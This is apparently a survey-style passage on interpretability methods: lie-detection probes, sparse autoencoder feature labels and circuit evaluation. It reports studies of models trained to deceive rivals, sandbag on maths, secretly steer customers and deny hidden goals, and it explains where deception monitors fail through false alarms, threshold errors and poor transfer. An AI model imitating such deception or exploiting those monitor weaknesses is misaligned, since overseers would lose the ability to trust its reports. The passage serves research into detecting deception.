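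Control tasks also cannot detect when a probe relies on a correlate of the property. Randomizing the labels removes their correlation with everything else, including "yesterday", so a probe that relies on that word can still be highly selective.

### When two properties have the same labels

Researchers usually report results for truth and deception probes as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means it ranks every pair the wrong way round.

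A truth probe with an AUROC near 0 on a deceptive model might seem to show that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a simpler explanation using a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe could be reading the true bit or the answer that the game prescribes:

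| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score if the probe reads truth | Score if it reads the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |

Suppose the researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in those conversations, so training a probe for either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more conversations with allies cannot reveal the aliasing.

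On conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one, whatever the network. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3 to two trials where the true bit is 1, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two where it is 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.75. For the prescribed answer, the labels are reversed, so only one pair is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.25.

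Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out trials, so the truth could still be decoded from the model's activations.

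The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for all of the gain. The probe might also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe trained on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This suggests the probe was not just reading a copy, but that model had only been instructed to deceive, and rewards did not produce reliable deception in this variant. Probes can also score well despite aliasing. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

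Training a new probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed. Truth probes refitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials. A single probe, fitted under a separate reference instruction and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

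The largest gap came from one variant where the refitted probe had a truth score of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A researcher with only the refitted probe might conclude that this instruction made the model hide the truth. But freezing isn't always better. One probe trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on the queue problems, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

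### False alarms from deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect strategic deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training examples put the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The statements stop early, as in "The blue whale is the", so the probe cannot rely on whether they turn out to be true. The probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. It also reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones.

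That second result depended on an error in setting the threshold, the score above which the probe flags a response. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each response by its average token score. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC would not have revealed the error because it doesn't use a threshold.

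A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that monitoring requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are lies, and a probe with that rate catches 73% of them. It will flag 73 lies and 999 honest responses. Coverage is 73%, but exclusion is only about 7% because most of the flagged responses are honest. The 1% rate is also specific to the honest text the researcher used to set the threshold, and the probe can flag other honest text much more often.

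Natarajan and colleagues found that the original type of probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. A customer had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes and failed to deal with them promptly. A probe trained with instructions about outright lying correctly classified the answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it tracks whether the model says what it is supposed to say rather than whether it tells the truth, much like the probes trained on allies.

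They then compared one general probe with probes matched to 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The original probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, raised this by 0.032. Using a matched probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but they chose each matched probe because it scored best on the test data, which exaggerates the gain.

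Two further checks suggest that some of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the probe matched to that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases. But it ranked among the top three probes in only eight, so knowing the kind of deception doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

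### Transfer to other kinds of lies

A probe may fail in a new setting because the activations lack the information or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Training a second probe on data from the new setting helps tell these apart. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on three other deception datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information.

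Yoo and Skapars recovered some of the loss without labeled examples from the new settings. They had a language model describe the main directions of variation in the role-playing activations and judge which captured something general about deception. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

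Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on plain fabrications and applied them to models that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.16, although probes trained on the denial dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95. At the default threshold, a standard linear probe caught at most 1% of these lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lies in opposite ways. Jayabahu's work suggests that the probes may instead have learned to detect departures from expected behaviour, which the experiment doesn't rule out. Safety training encourages models not to reveal hazardous knowledge, so such a probe would score these denials as honest.

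Lies that models learn in training are harder for probes to detect than lies they are prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, and to deny them when asked. The 2025 type of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classifies correctly) of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on these denials, where 0.50 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them.

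Results like these also depend on whether the models are really lying. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may repeat it without believing anything either way. In most earlier models of this kind, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs, so they kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about its hidden behaviour.

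More varied training data did not help the 2025 type of probe in their tests, but a later, much larger effort did better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. Their most flexible probe was a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with identical structure, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text could distinguish the lies from the honest denials, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

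This comparison alone cannot rule out that the probe recognizes some other difference between the two models. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared each model's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. AUROCs were at least 0.904 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the model that underperformed at maths. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, so at least some of the earlier failures were due to the probes and not to missing information. But a much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

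One of the eight models secretly steered paying business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. When it denied the steering to business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona with free users doesn't believe it has the goal, which would make the denial honest. That may be right, but if researchers can reclassify any missed lie as a sincere belief, no result could count against the probe. They need to choose an independent test of belief before they see the probe's scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues did have further evidence for the maths model, where the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour.

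### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe that tracks exactly the right property may still be reading information that has no effect on the output. In an early test for this, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found the direction a probe reads, removed it from the activations and checked whether the network's performance changed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as an estimate of the information's causal contribution. The removal has to be complete, because a leftover trace could still influence the output, and selective, because removing other information could itself cause the change.

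Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe reads also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and broke its activations into dictionary features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's answer. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Ablating features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, while ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

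The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which makes this order less surprising. The gap also narrowed when they chose features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Ablating shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that mattered only to the probe. The ablations also did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The experiment shows that the shared features influence the answer, but not that the model uses them to determine what is true.

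Jayabahu's probes show that the most accurate probe need not have the most influence on the model's answers. In Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive, adding the direction from the more accurate probe, trained on both allies and rivals, made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version only instructed to deceive, adding the direction from the less accurate probe, trained on allies alone, had a much larger effect. When the true bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the more accurate probe. Even a large effect would not prove that the model uses the true bit, because adding the same direction every time may just push the model towards answering 1.

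### A two-sided test for a probe

For a lie-detection probe, a test that could fail in both directions might go as follows:

1. State whether the claim is that lies are decodable, that the probe tracks them, or that the network uses the information. Say which models and settings the claim covers.
2. List other properties that have nearly the same labels in the training data, such as disobeying an instruction or playing a role. Build contrast sets in which they differ from lying, including honest answers where the role calls for a lie, and put such cases in both the training and the test data.
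3. Add hard negatives that resemble lies, such as fiction, honest mistakes and truthful discussions of deception. Report the false-positive rate for each type, because a good average can hide a type that the probe nearly always flags.
4. Run the same procedure with random labels and on an untrained network, and compare the probe with simply asking the model whether it lied.
5. Set the threshold on separate honest responses at a stated false-positive rate, then report the share of lies caught and the exclusion expected at a realistic rate of lying. With no false alarms in 300 honest responses, the true rate could still be 1%.
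6. Freeze the probe and the threshold, and test them on kinds of lies that were absent from training. Then train a second probe on the new data. If only the second one works, the information is there but the original probe has not learned to read it.
7. If the claim is that the network uses the information, change that information and measure the effect on the output. Compare it with the effect of random directions and of directions fitted to scrambled labels, and check that the model still gives coherent answers.

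Labeled lies are often the hardest requirement to meet, because developers may have no examples from a model they have not yet caught lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Such a statement is false whichever model makes it, so the same examples can train probes for many models. The researchers then tested whether the probes transferred to the denials of hidden goals.

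## Dictionary features and their labels: testing where the feature should fire and does not

A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen, such as lying. Training a sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of directions, and researchers must then find out what each one responds to. There are too many of these features for people to read examples of each, so language models now write most of the labels, and other language models grade them.

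### How features get their labels

The usual procedure comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For dictionary features, it has three steps:

1. Run the network over a large corpus and collect ten to twenty short passages on which the feature fires strongly.
2. Show the passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what makes the feature fire.
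3. Give the description to a second language model, and have it predict where the feature fires in a mix of active and inactive texts.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of doing the third step. In simulation, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In detection, it predicts whether the feature fires for each text as a whole. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens match the label.

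### Why the labels come out too broad

The first step uses only passages where the feature fires, so they cannot contradict a label that is too broad. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data happens to follow "Hello", the model will probably leave that condition out of the label, and the label will still get a perfect score because the test texts come from the same data. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) cite a real case from the OpenAI work, in which a neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" scored highly.

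The inactive texts in the third step are supposed to catch such errors, but they are usually random, and few random texts contain the word "stop". Testing equal numbers of active and inactive texts hides the problem further. Suppose a label fits every active text and 10% of inactive ones. In a test with 50 of each, the label is right about all 50 active texts and 45 of the inactive ones, so it scores 95%. But if the feature fires on 0.1% of all texts, then out of 100,000 texts it fires on 100, and the label fits those 100 plus 9,990 others. The feature therefore fires on about 1% of the texts that fit its label.

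In general, if the feature fires on a share b of all texts, and the label fits a share c of the active texts and a share f of the inactive ones, then

score on a balanced test = (c + 1 − f) / 2

exclusion = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

The base rate b appears only in the second formula. With b at 0.1% and perfect coverage, the results are:

| Inactive texts that fit the label | Score on a balanced test | Exclusion |
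|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 50% |

A test with 50 inactive texts cannot reliably distinguish the last two rows. If the label fits 1% of inactive texts, there is a 61% chance that it fits none of the 50 and gets a perfect score, despite an exclusion of 9%.

Changing the scoring formula does not solve this if the texts stay the same. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) calls mean accuracy misleading when features are inactive far more often than active, and instead uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But on the balanced test above, the label that fits 10% of inactive texts has a precision of 91% and an F1 score of 95%. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that a label matches and the share of inactive texts that it rejects, so a label that fits everything scores zero.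 But it uses only four texts of each kind, and a label that fits 10% of inactive texts has a 66% chance of fitting none of the four inactive ones.

### Testing neuron labels for both errors

If texts that fit a label are too rare to find by random sampling, researchers can write them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* for 300 of the OpenAI labels, all from the top 0.6% by simulation score. To test exclusion, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. To test coverage, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the label.

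Exclusion averaged 0.64 and coverage averaged 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The original scores did not predict which labels would do badly, since their correlation with the new results was −0.1. However, all 300 original scores were at least 0.8, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect.

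Huang and colleagues trace the high simulation scores to the choice of texts. OpenAI computed each score on only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", and one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the five random texts will reveal the error in about one test in 2,000.

They then tested whether the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. For a label about years, they gave the network prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and patched in the neuron's activation from a different prompt. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the labeled concepts in this causal sense.

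Gao and colleagues warned that broad labels would become a bigger problem as dictionaries grew and their features became rarer and more specific. They also found that measuring precision (exclusion) with a language model as the judge takes a very large amount of computation. If a label fits one text in 1,000, finding 100 examples takes about 100,000 readings. They instead described each feature by short word patterns. For each text that activated the feature, they looked for the shortest ending that still activated it, then checked which tokens they could replace without losing the effect. Searching for such patterns takes little computation, so they could measure both precision and recall. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had 0.06 and 0.05. A low score may mean only that word patterns cannot express what the feature responds to.

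Two years later, Dugan and colleagues described the same bias as a limitation "shared by the current literature". They had built a detector for AI-written text out of dictionary features, so that a reviewer could read the labels and see why it flagged a document. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns. About half of these labels were nearly perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A reviewer who reads an overly broad label will think the detector relies on something more general than it does.

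### What a score owes to the test

A good score may not depend on the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionary features with their labels and scores. The active texts there are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the middle token has the strongest activation. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels.

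The website does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. If the marks in inactive texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly ahead. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 without using their positions in the inactive texts.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the middle token, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The labels may well have been informative, but a score of 0.838 can't show that when a rule that ignores the label scores higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random points, one commercial scoring model had a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so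 those labels did carry information.

Scores also depend on which texts the researcher draws. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the sample of active texts, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, a small model, the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Average scores over many features were fairly stable, but individual scores were not. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks a few high-scoring features to study may therefore be picking features that scored well by chance.

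### Feature sensitivity

Huang and colleagues wrote their test texts from the labels, so if a neuron did not activate, the label was wrong. Tian and colleagues point out that a neuron is part of the network, whereas a dictionary feature is an approximation that a second model has learned. If a feature does not activate, the label may describe the feature badly, or the feature may track its concept badly. Their test, described earlier, therefore uses no label. It measures a feature's sensitivity as the share of ten texts, written to imitate the feature's own examples, that activate it.

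They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they were shortened. Most of these features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that had a standard label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not fire on at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

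With only ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores suggest. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23, because a feature with that sensitivity would score 0.2 or less in fewer than one test in 10,000.

The blinded human check makes it unlikely that poor imitations caused the low scores. The annotators found most of the 62 failed imitations indistinguishable from real examples and rated only one as unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not approving everything. The generated texts were not copies either, since they shared runs of five or more tokens with the real examples slightly less often than the real examples did with each other.

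Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of sparse autoencoder that they tested on smaller dictionaries. Their filters removed 51% of features at the smaller Gemma Scope size and 79% at the larger, so the average for the larger size covers a more selected group of features. Tian and colleagues suspect that the filters favour simple features, and nobody knows how sensitive the rare and context-dependent ones are.

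### Absorption

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is one known cause of poor sensitivity. Sparse autoencoders learn to use as few active features as possible for each text. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and one for algebra. Both should fire on a text about algebra, since algebra is part of mathematics. But if the algebra feature's direction also includes the mathematics direction, that feature alone can produce the same sum as the two together. Training pushes the dictionary towards this solution because it uses fewer active features, and the mathematics feature stops firing on algebra.

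A researcher who looks only at texts on which the feature fires will not notice the gap, because those texts are all about mathematics and the label "mathematics" covers them perfectly. The gap appears only in texts about algebra. The network itself may represent mathematics in the same way in both kinds of text, in which case the gap exists only in the dictionary. A larger dictionary has room for more narrow features that can absorb parts of broad ones, which may explain some of the decline in sensitivity. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Matryoshka autoencoders, a design meant to reduce problems of this kind, showed the same decline.

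To check for absorption, a researcher can see which other features fire on the texts where the broad feature unexpectedly does not. If the algebra feature fires on most of these texts and its direction overlaps with the mathematics direction, absorption is likely. In that case, the two features together may detect mathematics well even though neither does so alone. Tian and colleagues suggest studying such groups of features as a next step.

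### Random baselines

A label can describe a feature correctly even if the feature reveals nothing about what the network learned. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues found similar label scores for dictionaries trained on networks with random weights and on trained networks. This is consistent with how much the probes could read from untrained BERT. A dictionary for an untrained network can contain a feature that fires on "stop", and "stop" is the right label for it.

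In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks and randomized parts of the autoencoder. These baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders on standard tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and of how well single features pick out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on a test of editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

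These baselines were only partly random. In the one that came closest to matching the trained dictionary, each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means identical directions). The encoder, which decides when a feature fires, trained freely. A stricter baseline fixed the encoder at random values and learned only the firing thresholds and output directions. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The label score can therefore detect features that fire more or less at random, but it barely distinguishes learned directions from mostly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested each feature on 50 texts where it was active and 50 random texts where it was inactive, and the worked example above shows that this kind of test is lenient. A harder test might separate the dictionaries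 better. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current tests and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

In another experiment, the researchers trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations, which they made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions at a time. They could therefore check which directions each autoencoder found. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered three of the 3,200. The artificial directions occurred independently,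 unlike real concepts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

High figures for variance explained can mislead in real networks too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few very large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Gao and colleagues had found a similar gap when they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a scale from 0% for setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model, to 100% for leaving them unchanged. Yet the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

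Researchers compare dictionaries mainly with a standard set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures and advises against using two, which test what happens after researchers remove the features most closely tied to a concept. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer a dictionary trained. The label score was repeatable, varying by only about 0.5% between runs on the same dictionary, which fits van der Ben and colleagues' finding that averages are stable even when scores for single features are not. But Chanin could not compare the label score with a known answer, because artificial activations have no text to describe, and a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. When he compared four variants of one type of sparse autoencoder, differences between training runs were large enough to hide any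 difference in label scores between the variants.

### Labels that face a test before anyone uses them

Several newer methods test a label while writing it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have language models propose several labels for a feature, write texts that should activate it under each label, and then accept, reject or revise the labels based on the results. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the system narrowed the label to "can't".

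Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, the share of texts written from a label that activate the feature. This estimates how well the label excludes texts that don't activate the feature. Across 12 combinations of model and layer, generative accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 for Neuronpedia's labels and from 0.23 to 0.97 for the revised ones. The revised labels scored higher in every combination, although each combination included only ten features. The two sets of labels differed much less on the usual kind of score, which measures how well a model can use a label to predict activations on existing texts. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, both sets scored 0.65 on prediction, while generative accuracy was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.23 for the revised ones.

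*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to train the model that writes the labels. That model proposes several labels for a feature, and another model writes texts from each label. Training then favours the label whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible alternative whose texts did clearly worse. Neuronpedia had described one feature as coding syntax related to web development. A text written from that label did not activate the feature, but a text written from the new label, which mentioned the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained model's labels had a generative accuracy of 46%, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

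The training signal counts only the strongest activation among a label's texts, so a broad label can score highest even if only one of its texts happens to activate the feature. Generative accuracy itself, like any measure that tests only exclusion, favours labels that are too narrow and needs to be paired with a coverage test.

Better inactive texts can also expose labels that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones, so a label has to account for why the feature fires on some and not others. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests features that supposedly represent reasoning by inserting tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether the tokens alone activate it. If a "reasoning"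 feature fires when "therefore" is added to text that contains no reasoning, the label doesn't cover that case, since the feature is responding to a word that often accompanies reasoning.

McCann proposes testing a feature's label against the feature's neighbours, which are other features that often fire on the same texts. For a feature f and its neighbour g, the researcher picks one text on which only f fires and one on which only g fires, and a language model uses f's label to judge which text activates f. If the label fits both texts equally well, the model can only guess, and its score over many pairs will be about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test, but he did find that labels often fail to tell features apart. In a set of 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

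A shared label can still be accurate. Those 101 features come from two models and many layers, and several of them may fire on plural nouns in general. But the experts noted that some fire mainly in algebra or in scientific texts, so "plural nouns" is too broad a label for those. McCann's less demanding suggestion, dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, would penalize accurate and overly broad labels equally. The comparison with neighbours would also give an accurate label a low score if the neighbour fired on nearly the same texts for no reason that anyone can describe.

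### Bad labels and bad features

If a feature does not fire on a text that fits its label, the researcher needs to know whether to rewrite the label or distrust the feature. In most cases, the researcher can decide by testing the feature on both texts written from the label and texts written from the feature's own examples.

| Fires on texts written from the label | Fires on texts written from the examples | Likely explanation |
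|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Neither test shows a problem with exclusion |
| Rarely | Usually | The label is too broad |
| Rarely | Rarely | The feature covers its concept only in patches |
| Usually | Rarely | The label describes only part of what the examples show, or the imitations are poor |

The feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello" will rarely activate on texts written from the label "the name Tom". Its examples all contain "Hello Tom", so texts that imitate them probably will too, and the feature will fire. A better label is enough to fix this problem. If another feature has absorbed algebra from a mathematics feature, the mathematics feature's examples might include geometry, statistics and arithmetic. A model that imitates them may well write about algebra, and the mathematics feature will not fire on those texts, whether they came from the label or from the examples.

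Even then, a long enough label would be correct. "Mathematics other than algebra" describes the second feature as well as "Tom after Hello" describes the first. Whether the exception is a fault in the feature depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who only wants to predict when the feature fires can add the exception to the label. But monitoring a model for mathematics, or for harmful requests, requires a feature that fires on every case, which changing the label can't provide.

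The test with examples can also make a feature look patchy when it follows a precise rule. The model that writes the imitations and the people who check them both go mainly by meaning, so they may miss a trigger such as a line break or a word's position in the sentence. Changing the active examples one token at a time, as Gao and colleagues did to find their word patterns, can reveal such a trigger. If a label that mentions the trigger then predicts the feature's activations on new texts, the feature was consistent.

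## Circuits: testing sufficiency, necessity and the alternatives

A circuit is a larger claim than a feature label because it is meant to account for a whole task. The best-known circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some of these heads copy an earlier name to the output, and others use the repetition of "John" to stop them from copying "John" (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026).

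To find such heads, a researcher also runs the network on a sentence with three different names, such as "When Sarah and Jamie went to the shop, April gave a drink to". The researcher then repeats the first run, patching in one head's activation from the second, and measures how much the logit difference falls. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

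Automated methods usually search for connections, called edges, instead of heads. ACDC goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two sentences. Other methods train a mask that selects which edges to keep. All of these methods produce a list of parts, but showing which algorithm the parts carry out requires a separate test.

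### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually want a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's output when everything outside it is replaced. It is complete if nothing outside it can also do the task, and minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

The usual score for faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

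where m(M) is the average logit difference of the full network, m(C) is the average with everything outside the circuit replaced, and m(∅) is the average with everything replaced. If these are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by putting the circuit's complement, which is everything outside the circuit, into the same formula in place of C. The ideal score is then 0, because the complement should achieve nothing.

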